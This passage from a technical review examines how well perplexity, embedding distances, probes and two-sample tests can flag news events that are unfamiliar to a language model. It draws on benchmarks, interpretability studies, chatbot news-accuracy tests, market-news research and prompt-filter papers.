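Most of the signal disappears when the texts being compared are closer in date. Das and colleagues describe a dataset by other researchers that compares scientific papers from February 2023, the last month in a model's training data, with papers from March 2023. At a 1% false positive rate, the best model-based score identified 2.5% of the February papers, compared with 1% for guessing. Using a few words chosen by frequency identified slightly more, 2.7%. Vocabulary differed even between consecutive months. The March papers were about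 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting tag from a conference with a March deadline. Only "GPT-4" relates to news, but both terms would be equally useful to a detector.

### A benchmark with matched texts

In *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues tried to remove such clues. They used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and chose training texts and unseen texts that resembled each other as closely as possible. In every category, the two groups match in number of texts, number of tokens and the frequencies of individual tokens. Where the data allows, they also match in quality and date. In a large collection of scientific papers, for instance, the average dates of the two groups are one day apart. The benchmark excludes unseen texts if 20% or more of their 13-word sequences occur in the training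 data. A classifier based on word counts, like the one that almost solved WikiMIA, did no better than chance on this benchmark.

| OLMo 2, average of four model sizes | Perplexity | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| All stages of training | 0.56 to 0.74, average 0.65 | 0.57 to 0.75, average 0.66 |
| Initial training on general text and code | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The best of the 18 methods had an average AUROC of 0.68. The averages look similar to the WikiMIA results but have a different cause. Collections of mathematics problems written for training and testing models were by far the easiest to detect, and they raise the figures for the later stages. On the scientific papers, the eight most effective methods averaged 0.50.

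The figures for initial training are more relevant to news. They suggest that training a model on a text lowers its perplexity only slightly, when the texts being compared match in period and wording. This agrees with the same-period results for Pythia and extends them to a newer model with up to 32 billion parameters. Memory of the older pages is therefore unlikely to explain most of the separation on WikiMIA.

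But the benchmark cannot measure how much of the rest comes from events, because matching the dates removes the difference that a detector of new events should respond to. *OLMo-Detect* also contains no news collection, and it leaves out Wikipedia because no suitable unseen pages were available.

A second version of the benchmark drops the matching and picks training texts at random. This changed the AUROC of individual methods by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, AUROC rose by 0.29 for perplexity and fell by 0.31 for a score that divides a text's surprisal by its compressed size. Confounds can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one, as Saghir found with text length.

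### Isolating the event

An AUROC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA therefore reflects more than the newer pages' coverage of events that the model's training data could not include. Those pages also have later dates, different names and less familiar phrasing. Some of these other differences may have lowered the AUROC, so subtracting their effects is not a reliable way to isolate the contribution of the events, and 0.7 is not an upper limit on what event novelty could achieve in a cleaner comparison.

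To combine the two lines of research, researchers could pair each report of an event after a model's cutoff with a report of an older event of the same kind, such as two bridge collapses or two elections. They could remove the dates, replace new names with equally rare older ones, and match the length and source. They would score both reports under the old model and under a similar model with a later cutoff. If the newer reports still had higher surprisal under the old model, but not under the later one, the unfamiliar events would be the most likely reason. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

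The WikiMIA figure probably overstates how easily the Eiffel Tower report could be detected. A Wikipedia page about a new event usually introduces people, organisations and dates that are absent from older text, which can raise surprisal. The report has a famous old name, common words and "Tuesday" as its only date. The sentence pairs are a closer comparison. In those, the event made a consistent difference between two nearly identical sentences, but the difference was mostly too small to notice when comparing unrelated sentences.

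## What models' internal states and answers show about unknown events

Perplexity and embedding distance each reduce a model's processing of a text to one number, which depends heavily on wording, genre and length. The hidden states may still contain clearer information about whether an event is unfamiliar. Saghir's results on hateful tweets are one reason to check, because a classifier trained on labelled examples separated the tweets better than distance did with the same features.

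### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, while the model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind computes

P(unfamiliar) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a hidden state, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, a probe learns which direction separates the labelled groups, so it can use a difference that would make up a tiny part of a distance. Price and colleagues (2024) found that probes could separate past events from future ones with about 90% accuracy.

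A probe can learn any cue that differs between the two groups of inputs it is trained to tell apart, such as dates or names. Even when it learns the intended cue, its accuracy shows only that the hidden states contain the information, which the model may not use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden states and check whether the output changes.

Suppose the Eiffel Tower collapses and someone asks a chatbot about it an hour later. A good response depends on three things:

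- **Signal:** the hidden states differ from those for a familiar event.
- **Interpretation:** the model treats the claim as possibly new, not as false.
- **Action:** the response reflects this, for instance because the chatbot searches the web.

A chatbot can fail at any of these, and most studies test only one or two.

### Signals for known and unknown names

The best evidence for a signal concerns names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study two Gemma 2 models from Google and Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates a model's hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, is active on only some tokens.

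The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For every feature, they computed how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. They scored each feature by the difference between those rates on the type of name where the difference was smallest, then picked the features with the highest scores. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and another on the correct names "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

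Unknown names are harder to predict, so Ferrando and colleagues checked whether the features measure the same thing as perplexity. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between the features and the probability of the token that occurred (0.00 to 0.05 for the unknown-name features). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on only 0.5% of tokens. If that feature is treated as simply on or off, the correlation would be only about −0.04 even if those tokens were half a standard deviation less probable than average. But a direct comparison of probabilities also found that tokens with an active unknown-name feature were only modestly less probable than others, so the feature does seem to contain information that surprisal lacks.

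The closest they came to testing news was with the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs.

| Model | Known-name feature active | Unknown-name feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The unknown-name features missed between 24% and 47% of the new titles. Some misses are unavoidable, because a new song can share its title with an old one. Ferrando and colleagues selected the features for responding to any name about which a model can recall nothing, whether or not the name is new. For example, Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player in their data, counts as unknown to Gemma 2 2B regardless of when he played.

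### Changing the signal

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the features affect answers. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state h, a technique called steering:

h_new = h + α · d

Adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse to answer almost every time. It refused slightly less often with the known-name direction added, and in one example it made up an answer about a player who does not exist. However, the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden states. The direction can cause refusals at that strength, but it might not at the much weaker levels that occur naturally.

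Their second test is more convincing on this point. They changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the direction also reduced refusals, but adding the known-name direction did not. These experiments link the signal to one action, declining to answer.

When asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B favoured "yes" even for unknown names, although its hidden states contained a usable signal of which names it knew.

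Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and followed how the features affected one another on single prompts. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologised and gave no answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it has no information about.

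Results from the copy suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for known names and known answers suppress that group. Jordan's name activates these suppressing features, but Batkin's does not, so the "can't answer" features stay active for Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues then tested this in the original model. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

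Contrary to what Lindsey and colleagues expected, activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to produce a refusal. Their interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and they conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successes.

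### A famous name in an unknown event

In both studies the signal concerns names, but many important events happen to famous people and places. "Eiffel Tower" would presumably activate the known-name features whether or not the tower had collapsed. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's mechanism is typical, those features would suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model would answer confidently from older information. Nobody has tested this on news, but one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples has the same structure.

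Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The name was familiar but the requested fact was missing, as when a model is asked about a famous building on the day it collapses.

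A signal tied to the whole question would avoid this problem. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the tokens just before a chat model's answer and found a feature that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. But on ordinary text, the feature was also active in sentences such as one saying that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". A news report can say that the police don't know something even when nothing in it is new to the model, and a report of a collapse can express no uncertainty even when the event is new to the model.

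### Unfamiliar or false

A model that has only older information about the Eiffel Tower has good grounds to reject the claim that it collapsed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, provide a way to state the problem. They define three possible statuses for a statement φ, given a model's internal knowledge K:

- true, if P(φ | K) reaches a chosen threshold;
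- false, if P(not φ | K) reaches a chosen threshold;
- neither, if both fall short.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", represented things the models could not have learned. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false, even when an added procedure let them abstain. A probe trained on all three kinds of statement distinguished them much better. The researchers conclude that the hidden states contain a third signal, distinct from those for truth and falsehood.

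When asked directly to choose among the three labels, the models tended to overuse one. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, chose "false" too often. The hidden states contained information that could separate the unfamiliar from the false, but the models used it poorly when answering.

The invented names make this result hard to apply to news. Words like "Staakess" and "candigemia" are unusual token sequences, so the probe may partly detect strange spelling, which perplexity could detect too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented statements need further validation and suggest texts from after a training cutoff as one option for a more natural test.

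Their definitions also imply that a third category would not help with the most surprising news. Suppose both thresholds are 0.95, and consider three claims, with invented probabilities, that are all true on the day someone makes them.

| Claim | P(φ given K) | P(not φ given K) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named candidate has won an election held after the cutoff | 0.40 | 0.60 | Neither |
| An unknown village has a new mayor | 0.30 | 0.70 | Neither |
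| The Eiffel Tower has collapsed | 0.01 | 0.99 | False |

The election result settles a question that the training data left open, but the collapse contradicts something the training data strongly supports. A perfect probe for this kind of truth would therefore class the claim that the collapse happened as false. This applies more strongly to events with less precedent. Treating the claim as new also requires information that enough time has passed since the training data for the world to have changed.

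*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) comes closer to separating new information from false information. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned small models to act on any statement placed in a special part of the prompt as if it were their own knowledge. Some statements described invented events dated after the training cutoff, such as CERN announcing a new fundamental force in March 2026. The fine-tuned models attributed these events to the prompt more often than they did other false statements. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the models had no prior knowledge of the events, but the models could also have been responding to the dates in the statements.

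They also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. Before fine-tuning, a false statement in the prompt made these words surface much more strongly than normal. A true report of an unprecedented event might do the same, but all the surprising statements in this test were false.

### The implied year and the stated year

To conclude that a claim may be new, a model needs some estimate of how old its information is. The verb-tense test described earlier shows that models contain such information, because the year at which a model switches from "was" to "is" falls, on average, within a year of its true cutoff.

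Van Adrichem and colleagues traced this switch to a single direction in the hidden states of OLMo 2 7B, at the last token of the year. Replacing the value along that direction with the value from another year changed the tense the model predicted, so the model uses this signal, at least for grammar. Two attempts to recover the current year from factual knowledge instead of grammar gave no clear result.

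A model can also state the current year when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this answer comes from a later stage of training, when developers fine-tune the model on example conversations. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 1B's answers varied with the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, it always answered 2023. Fine-tuning on conversations with every year moved forward by 200 changed the answer to 2223 but left the implied year near 2020.

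Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. To test how much this changes, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B with a system prompt naming the year 2023, then named every year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases and the implied year in 1.7%. Five of those years show the pattern:

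| Year in the system prompt | Stated year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 |

The 1.7% figure may understate how much the implied year can shift in practice. The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 target years could have matched. A chatbot is usually in use a year or two after its cutoff, and the 2029 example shows that a shift of a few years is sometimes possible.

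Two Qwen 3.5 models stated the right year every time, but the implied year matched in 53.3% of cases for the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest Qwen 3.5 model in the test, and in only 1.1% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Directly editing the weights of OLMo 2 1B could move the implied year to within six years of the target, but then the stated year hardly changed.

A correct answer to "What year is it?" is therefore poor evidence that the rest of a model's processing takes the date into account. The study did not test whether a date in the prompt makes a model more likely to treat a surprising report as new. The date might have this effect, because a model can refer to it when reasoning in words, even if its predictions of verb tense still follow the training data.

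### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) reports that ChatGPT answered "That didn’t happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. The version WIRED used had a training cutoff of September 2024.

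Perplexity, an AI search service that shares its name with the measure, also rejected the premise. It described Maduro as president "as of late 2025" and suggested that claims to the contrary came from misinformation. Marcus, a critic of current language models whom WIRED consulted, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that the chatbots from Anthropic and Google did not make this mistake. He also found that ChatGPT answered correctly a couple of hours later.

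Perplexity's answer included a date for its own information, which was a reason to consider that the event might be more recent, but Perplexity still concluded that the claim was false. This seems to have been a failure of interpretation. However, we cannot determine from the wording of an answer whether the model's hidden states contained a signal of unfamiliarity.

The failure to search may have had little to do with the language model. CJR notes that chatbot companies use automated systems to decide which questions need a web search, and don't disclose how these systems work. ChatGPT searched and answered correctly when CJR's researchers asked it WIRED's question on January 5. They infer that the problem was inconsistency in when the chatbot searches. A spokesperson for the company Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing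 power on the answer.

Marcus suspects instead that OpenAI patched the problem by hand. Either explanation fits the change, and so does the larger number of articles a search could find by then. These were also single questions, and a chatbot's answers can vary from one attempt to the next. The case shows that a deployed chatbot can deny a real and widely reported event, but not how often this happens.

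### Chatbots on same-day news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured chatbots' accuracy on recent news in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages and put them to six chatbots with web search enabled. Each question had five possible answers, and every model's training cutoff was before the test.

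| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

The chatbots evidently didn't usually deny the news when asked such questions, although the multiple-choice format inflates their accuracy. On a separate day's questions, accuracy was 16 to 17% lower on average when they had to answer in their own words. More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant one. The test measures the success of the whole system, and a chatbot that searches on every question can succeed without an internal signal of unfamiliarity.

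With search switched off, the models tested answered between 51% and 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Some questions were about older background facts in a new article, such as when a Turkish district was created. Others may have had one answer much more plausible than the rest. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is therefore, like low perplexity, weak evidence that a model has any information about the event.

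Suzgun and colleagues also altered details in the questions so that each one assumed something false. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. This is the reverse of the error in the Maduro case, where chatbots rejected something true. Without outside evidence, reducing one error tends to increase the other. A chatbot that accepted every surprising premise would never have denied Maduro's capture, but it would also confirm a false claim that the Eiffel Tower had collapsed.

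Searching can reduce both errors, even when a chatbot is not especially good at noticing false premises. The chatbot that detected the most false premises (80%) came second in accuracy on the altered questions. The most accurate chatbot detected only 59% but was better at finding the right source.

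## Using the scores in operation

A system that doesn't search the web for every input has to decide for each one whether to answer, search or pass the text to a person. A novelty score can guide that decision if high values predict bad output, or if enough of its alarms are correct.

### Predicting bad output

Ren and colleagues tested the first condition with selective generation, in which a system withholds a summary or translation when a score predicts that it is poor. They ran 100 texts from each of four collections through their BBC-trained summarizer. Three paid raters scored each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median. These medians averaged 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chats.

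The table shows how well several scores predicted these ratings, measured by Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if a lower score always goes with a better summary and 0 if the two are unrelated. With 100 texts per collection, values below about 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The last row adds two percentile ranks, so a summary with higher perplexity than 70% of the others and a larger distance than 90% of them scores 160.

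| Score | BBC | CNN and *Daily Mail* | Reddit stories | Chats | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output distance combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

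Perplexity was least informative on the collections where the summaries were worst. Input distance was almost unrelated to summary quality within a collection, but clearly related to it across all four. It mostly reflected which collection a text came from, and summary quality differed between collections. An operator who receives only news would gain little from input distance. Combining perplexity with output distance helped within the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, where two of the three summaries with the worst combined scores read "All images are copyrighted".

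Ren and colleagues measured the benefit of abstaining by withholding increasing shares of the worst-scoring summaries and averaging the ratings of the rest. Over the whole range of abstention rates, the remaining summaries were about 4% better with the combined score than with perplexity alone. For translation, the gain was about 3% on an automatic quality measure. With the combined score, the system withheld chats and Reddit stories first, and kept nearly all the news until it was withholding about 30% of all texts.

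Unfamiliar input does not always lead to bad output. Vazhentsev and colleagues found worse output on unfamiliar input in every setting they tested, but some of those settings were extreme, such as giving French sentences to a model that translates from English. In Ren and colleagues' translation test, refusing every unfamiliar source would have withheld the best translations, which were of legal sentences from one such source. These averaged 0.781 on the automatic measure, compared with 0.674 for new sentences from the training source.

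Low perplexity does not guarantee a correct answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies models that copy strings of zeros and ones. It proves that if a model of a common type can confidently copy one string at any length, it copies some other long strings wrongly, even though the correct copy has almost the same low perplexity. The paper's tests, which included Google's Gemma 3 4B, compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one.

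Suppose such a string has 1,000 digits, and the model predicts all of them with near certainty except the last, to which it gives a probability of 0.001. That last digit adds 6.9 nats, or 0.007 when averaged over the string, so the perplexity of the correct copy is only 1.007. Averaging hides this error just as it hides "collapsed" in a long report. An operator would be even less likely to notice the error, because they can score only the model's own answer, which is all zeros and which the model predicts with near certainty throughout.

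Veličković and colleagues also show that choosing between models by perplexity can favor the less accurate one. On a two-way choice, a model that is right 80% of the time and always 70% confident has an average surprisal of 0.53 nats. A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has a higher average, 0.69 nats, because each of its errors has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. In their experiments, perplexity favored the less accurate model mostly when the test data differed from the training data, which is when an operator most wants a reliable score.

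### How many alarms are right

The second condition, that enough alarms are correct, depends on how common new events are in the input. Suppose that 1% of a million inputs concern a new event and that the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. The detector then raises false alarms on 49,500 of the 990,000 normal inputs. We can estimate the share of new-event inputs it catches from Hofmann and colleagues' results on articles about long Covid.

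| Detector | New-event inputs caught | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.4% | 3,140 | 49,500 | 6% |
| AP-OOD | 59.7% | 5,970 | 49,500 | 11% |
| A detector that misses nothing | 100% | 10,000 | 49,500 | 17% |

A perplexity detector misses 6,860 of the 10,000 new-event inputs, and 94% of its alarms are false. Catching all 10,000 would not reduce the number of false alarms, because those come from normal texts. For half the alarms to be right at the same catch rate, the threshold would have to accept 99.7% of normal texts instead of 95%. But a threshold that accepts more normal texts also catches fewer new events.

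The share of alarms that are true also falls as new events get rarer. If one input in 10,000 concerned a new event, about 31 of every 50,000 alarms would be true. The catch rate of 31.4% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary news, because medical vocabulary contributed to the scores of the long-Covid articles.

The alarms are right 6% of the time, compared with 1% for random alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it triggers a web search, the system searches on about 5% of inputs, and the false alarms mostly waste some computation. If it blocks the input or sends it to a person, 49,500 needless interruptions are probably too many.

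### One article or a thousand

Averaging over many articles can make a shift obvious even when it is barely detectable in one. In the first time-split study, perplexity was 6.3% higher than under the control model, a difference of 0.0615 nats per word. If ordinary articles vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, somewhat less than Janga and Zhan found in 200-token passages, this difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

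Averaging the scores of n independent articles divides the standard deviation by √n but leaves the rise unchanged. The table compares batches written entirely after the cutoff with batches of ordinary articles. The comparison is based on normal distributions and a known reference average, both of which are assumptions.

| Articles in the batch | Rise, in standard errors | AUROC | Batches caught with 5% false alarms |
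|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.93 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.00 | 100% |

For a single article, the score does little better than guessing. For a thousand, the rise is unmistakable.

The calculation assumes that surprisal is higher across the whole batch. If it were higher in only 1% of the articles, the average would rise by 0.0006 nats, and reaching 6.5 standard errors would take 10 million articles. A batch average can show that the news in general differs from a model's training data, but it is a poor way to find the first report of an event such as a tower collapse.

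### Two-sample tests

Two batches of text can differ in ways other than their averages. A two-sample test checks more generally whether they could plausibly have come from the same source. It computes a measure of the difference between them, then the probability that a difference at least that large would arise by chance if the source were the same. If that probability is below a threshold such as 5%, the test indicates a shift.

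Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests on images:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on a single number per input, such as surprisal. For every possible value, it compares the share of each batch that falls below that value, and it uses the largest gap.
- Maximum mean discrepancy works on whole vectors. It compares how similar inputs are within each batch with how similar they are across the two.
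- A domain classifier learns to tell the batches apart using half of the data. If it beats chance on the other half, the batches differ.

In the example above, the largest gap between old and new articles would be about 8 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need roughly 550 articles in each batch for a gap of that size to be significant.

The most successful combination in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each output of an image classifier and corrected for running many tests. They measured how often this combination detected alterations to images, ranging from faint noise to large rotations.

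| Alteration | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Any size, 10% of images affected | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Any size, all images affected | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Even with thousands of images, it was hard to detect small changes or changes that affected only a tenth of the images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding single outliers may work better when only a small share of the images changes. Their tests compare whole batches and don't show whether any one input is unfamiliar, although a domain classifier can rank inputs by how typical they look of the new batch.

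With enough data, these tests also detect changes that do not matter. They found a shift between the training and test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, although researchers treat the two sets as interchangeable. The training images of the digit 6 leaned slightly to the right, a difference that Rabanser and colleagues' check for harm classed as harmless. In another collection, photographs of objects from new angles set off the tests without reducing a classifier's accuracy.

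News changes in such ways all the time, so an election campaign, a football tournament or a new supplier of articles could set off an alarm without any unprecedented event. To check whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues propose having someone correctly label the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch, then measuring the model's accuracy on those inputs. This still requires someone to label inputs, but far fewer than checking the whole batch would.

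### Unusual news and financial markets

Economists have tracked a score much like perplexity over decades of news. Mamaysky and Glasserman (2016), in *Does Unusual News Forecast Market Stress?*, analysed 367,331 articles about 50 large financial companies, published between 1996 and 2014. For each month, they computed

H = −Σ pᵢ log mᵢ

Here pᵢ is phrase i's share of the month's common four-word phrases, and mᵢ is the estimated probability of its last word given the first three. H is therefore an average surprisal. They estimated the probabilities from a two-year window that ended three months earlier, so that a phrase would still count as unusual for a while after it first appeared.

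For example, "negative outlook on" had appeared 688 times before October 2011, never followed by "France". That month, during the European debt crisis, "negative outlook on France" appeared 13 times. If all 688 earlier uses fell within the window, the formula would give "France" a probability of 1/692, or a surprisal of 6.5 nats. Each word was familiar, but the combination was new. However, the score used only the 5,000 most frequent phrases of each month, so a single early report would not have affected it.

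The score also picked up trivia. In September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the phrase that contributed most to the unusualness of negative news came from notices about stock order imbalances. The phrase was unusual because the numbers were in the millions.

Unusualness was most useful when combined with negative wording. In regressions without other controls, a measure combining the two improved the fit to companies' future stock volatility (the size of the swings in their share prices) by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for negative wording alone and 0.09 for the unusualness of negative phrases alone. The improvement was much smaller once Mamaysky and Glasserman took past volatility into account, though the combined measure still helped. The journal version, *Does Unusual News Forecast Market Stress?* (2019), adds that unusual positive news forecasts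 lower volatility, so unusualness alone does not indicate whether volatility will rise.

Glasserman, Mamaysky and Qin (2023), in *New News is Bad News*, used a small neural language model instead of phrase counts to score 1.64 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022. Every month they retrained the model on the previous six months of news, with most weight on the latest, and computed the average surprisal of the new month's articles. Their measure is the change in this average from a year earlier. They limited the model's vocabulary to 10,000 words and replaced all other words with a single placeholder, so rare names could not dominate the score.

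A rise of one standard deviation in the score was followed by US stock returns about 3 percentage points lower over the next year. One peak came in January 2007, when articles about the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac contained wording to which the model assigned low probability and which became common during the financial crisis. However, Glasserman and colleagues chose such examples knowing what happened next.

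They also split the measure into two parts. The first compares this month's articles with those of a year earlier, using the year-old model to score both. The second compares the current model with the year-old one on this month's articles, which is the gap between a stale model and a control with the sign reversed. On new data, the second part did not help forecast returns, while the first explained 6% to 10% of the variation that a simple historical average left unexplained. Because the first part includes changes in how predictable the news is for any model, these results are weak evidence that surprisal isolates new events. The direction of the first part's relation to returns also changed over time.

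The most useful figure for monitoring batches is how much the measure fluctuates. In Glasserman and colleagues' data, with about 5,000 articles a month, its standard deviation was 0.061 nats, almost exactly the rise that looked clear in a batch of 1,000 articles. If the articles were independent and varied by 0.3 nats, chance alone would produce yearly changes of only about 0.006 nats. The actual changes were about ten times as large because articles from the same month share subjects and events. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but a rise of 6.5 standard errors, calculated as if articles were independent, may be only one standard deviation of the measure's usual fluctuation. Past monthly changes would give a more realistic threshold.

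### Filters for incoming prompts

Developers have built similar scores into filters that check prompts before they reach a language model. These filters are usually meant to stop harmful requests, on the theory that a filter trained on normal requests can catch kinds of attack that nobody has listed in advance.

In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues train a filter on harmless prompts only, about 40,000 of them. The filter embeds each new prompt with three separate open models, describes it by its position among its nearest neighbours, and flags it if that description would be improbable for a harmless prompt. On two collections of offensive messages, the filter caught 95% of the harmful texts while flagging 2.0% and 3.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best competing method. But the harmless texts were instructions written for chatbots and the offensive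 ones were tweets, so the difference in genre may explain some of this success.

Some of the filter's features depend on the other prompts in the same batch. One feature records whether any reference text falls inside the smallest circle around a new prompt that contains a set number of its neighbours in the batch. If hundreds of near-identical reports about a collapsed tower arrived together, each would have a small circle that might contain no reference text. The tight clustering that could make these reports look normal by Mahalanobis distance might therefore make them look unusual by this feature, though nobody has tested this on news.

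In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model. Their filter is a small GPT-2 model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and computes each prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the nearer class. A large distance triggers further training on the unfamiliar prompt instead of just blocking it. Unlike the filter in *Trust the Typical*, this one was initially trained with examples of attacks.

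In tests, the filter caught 95.5% of unfamiliar attacks, and 96.8% of its alarms about them were correct. The second figure depends on how common attacks were in the test. If they made up half of the prompts, the filter flagged about 3.2% of harmless prompts. With the same error rates, if only 1% of prompts were attacks, just 23% of alarms would be correct. An operator who trained the filter on every alarm would be training it mostly on harmless prompts.

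### Working without access to the model

Many of the scores require data that a commercial provider may withhold. What an operator can compute depends on what the provider returns:

| Available from the provider | Scores this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | Dates in the text; distances from a separate embedding model; perplexity under a separate language model |
| Probabilities of the generated tokens | Perplexity of the output |
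| Probabilities of the input tokens | Perplexity of the input; Min-K% |
| Hidden states | Distances at the model's own layers; probes |

Two-sample tests can use any of these. Asking the model whether it recognises a name or event also requires only text, but the answer can be unreliable, as it was with Gemma 2 2B.

The filter in *Trust the Typical* shows that a separate embedding model is enough to detect a change in genre or topic, because that only requires comparing the input with reference texts. It does not directly show what the provider's model was trained on. Perplexity under an open model has a related limitation, since it measures what is unfamiliar to the open model. If the open model has a later training cutoff than the provider's model, it may easily predict a report of an event that is new to the provider's model. If its cutoff is much earlier, it will add false alarms about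 events that the provider's model was trained on. The best substitute is an open model with a similar cutoff. It may not need to be large, because in the study of monthly web archives, size made little difference to how fast models became outdated.

An operator can also train its own scoring model. Glasserman and colleagues' model has only 177,488 parameters, and training it for every month from 1996 to 2022 took 21 hours on a server with four graphics processors. A model this small predicts text much worse than a modern one, so more of its surprisal comes from its own limitations. But the operator knows exactly which articles it was trained on and the date of the latest one.
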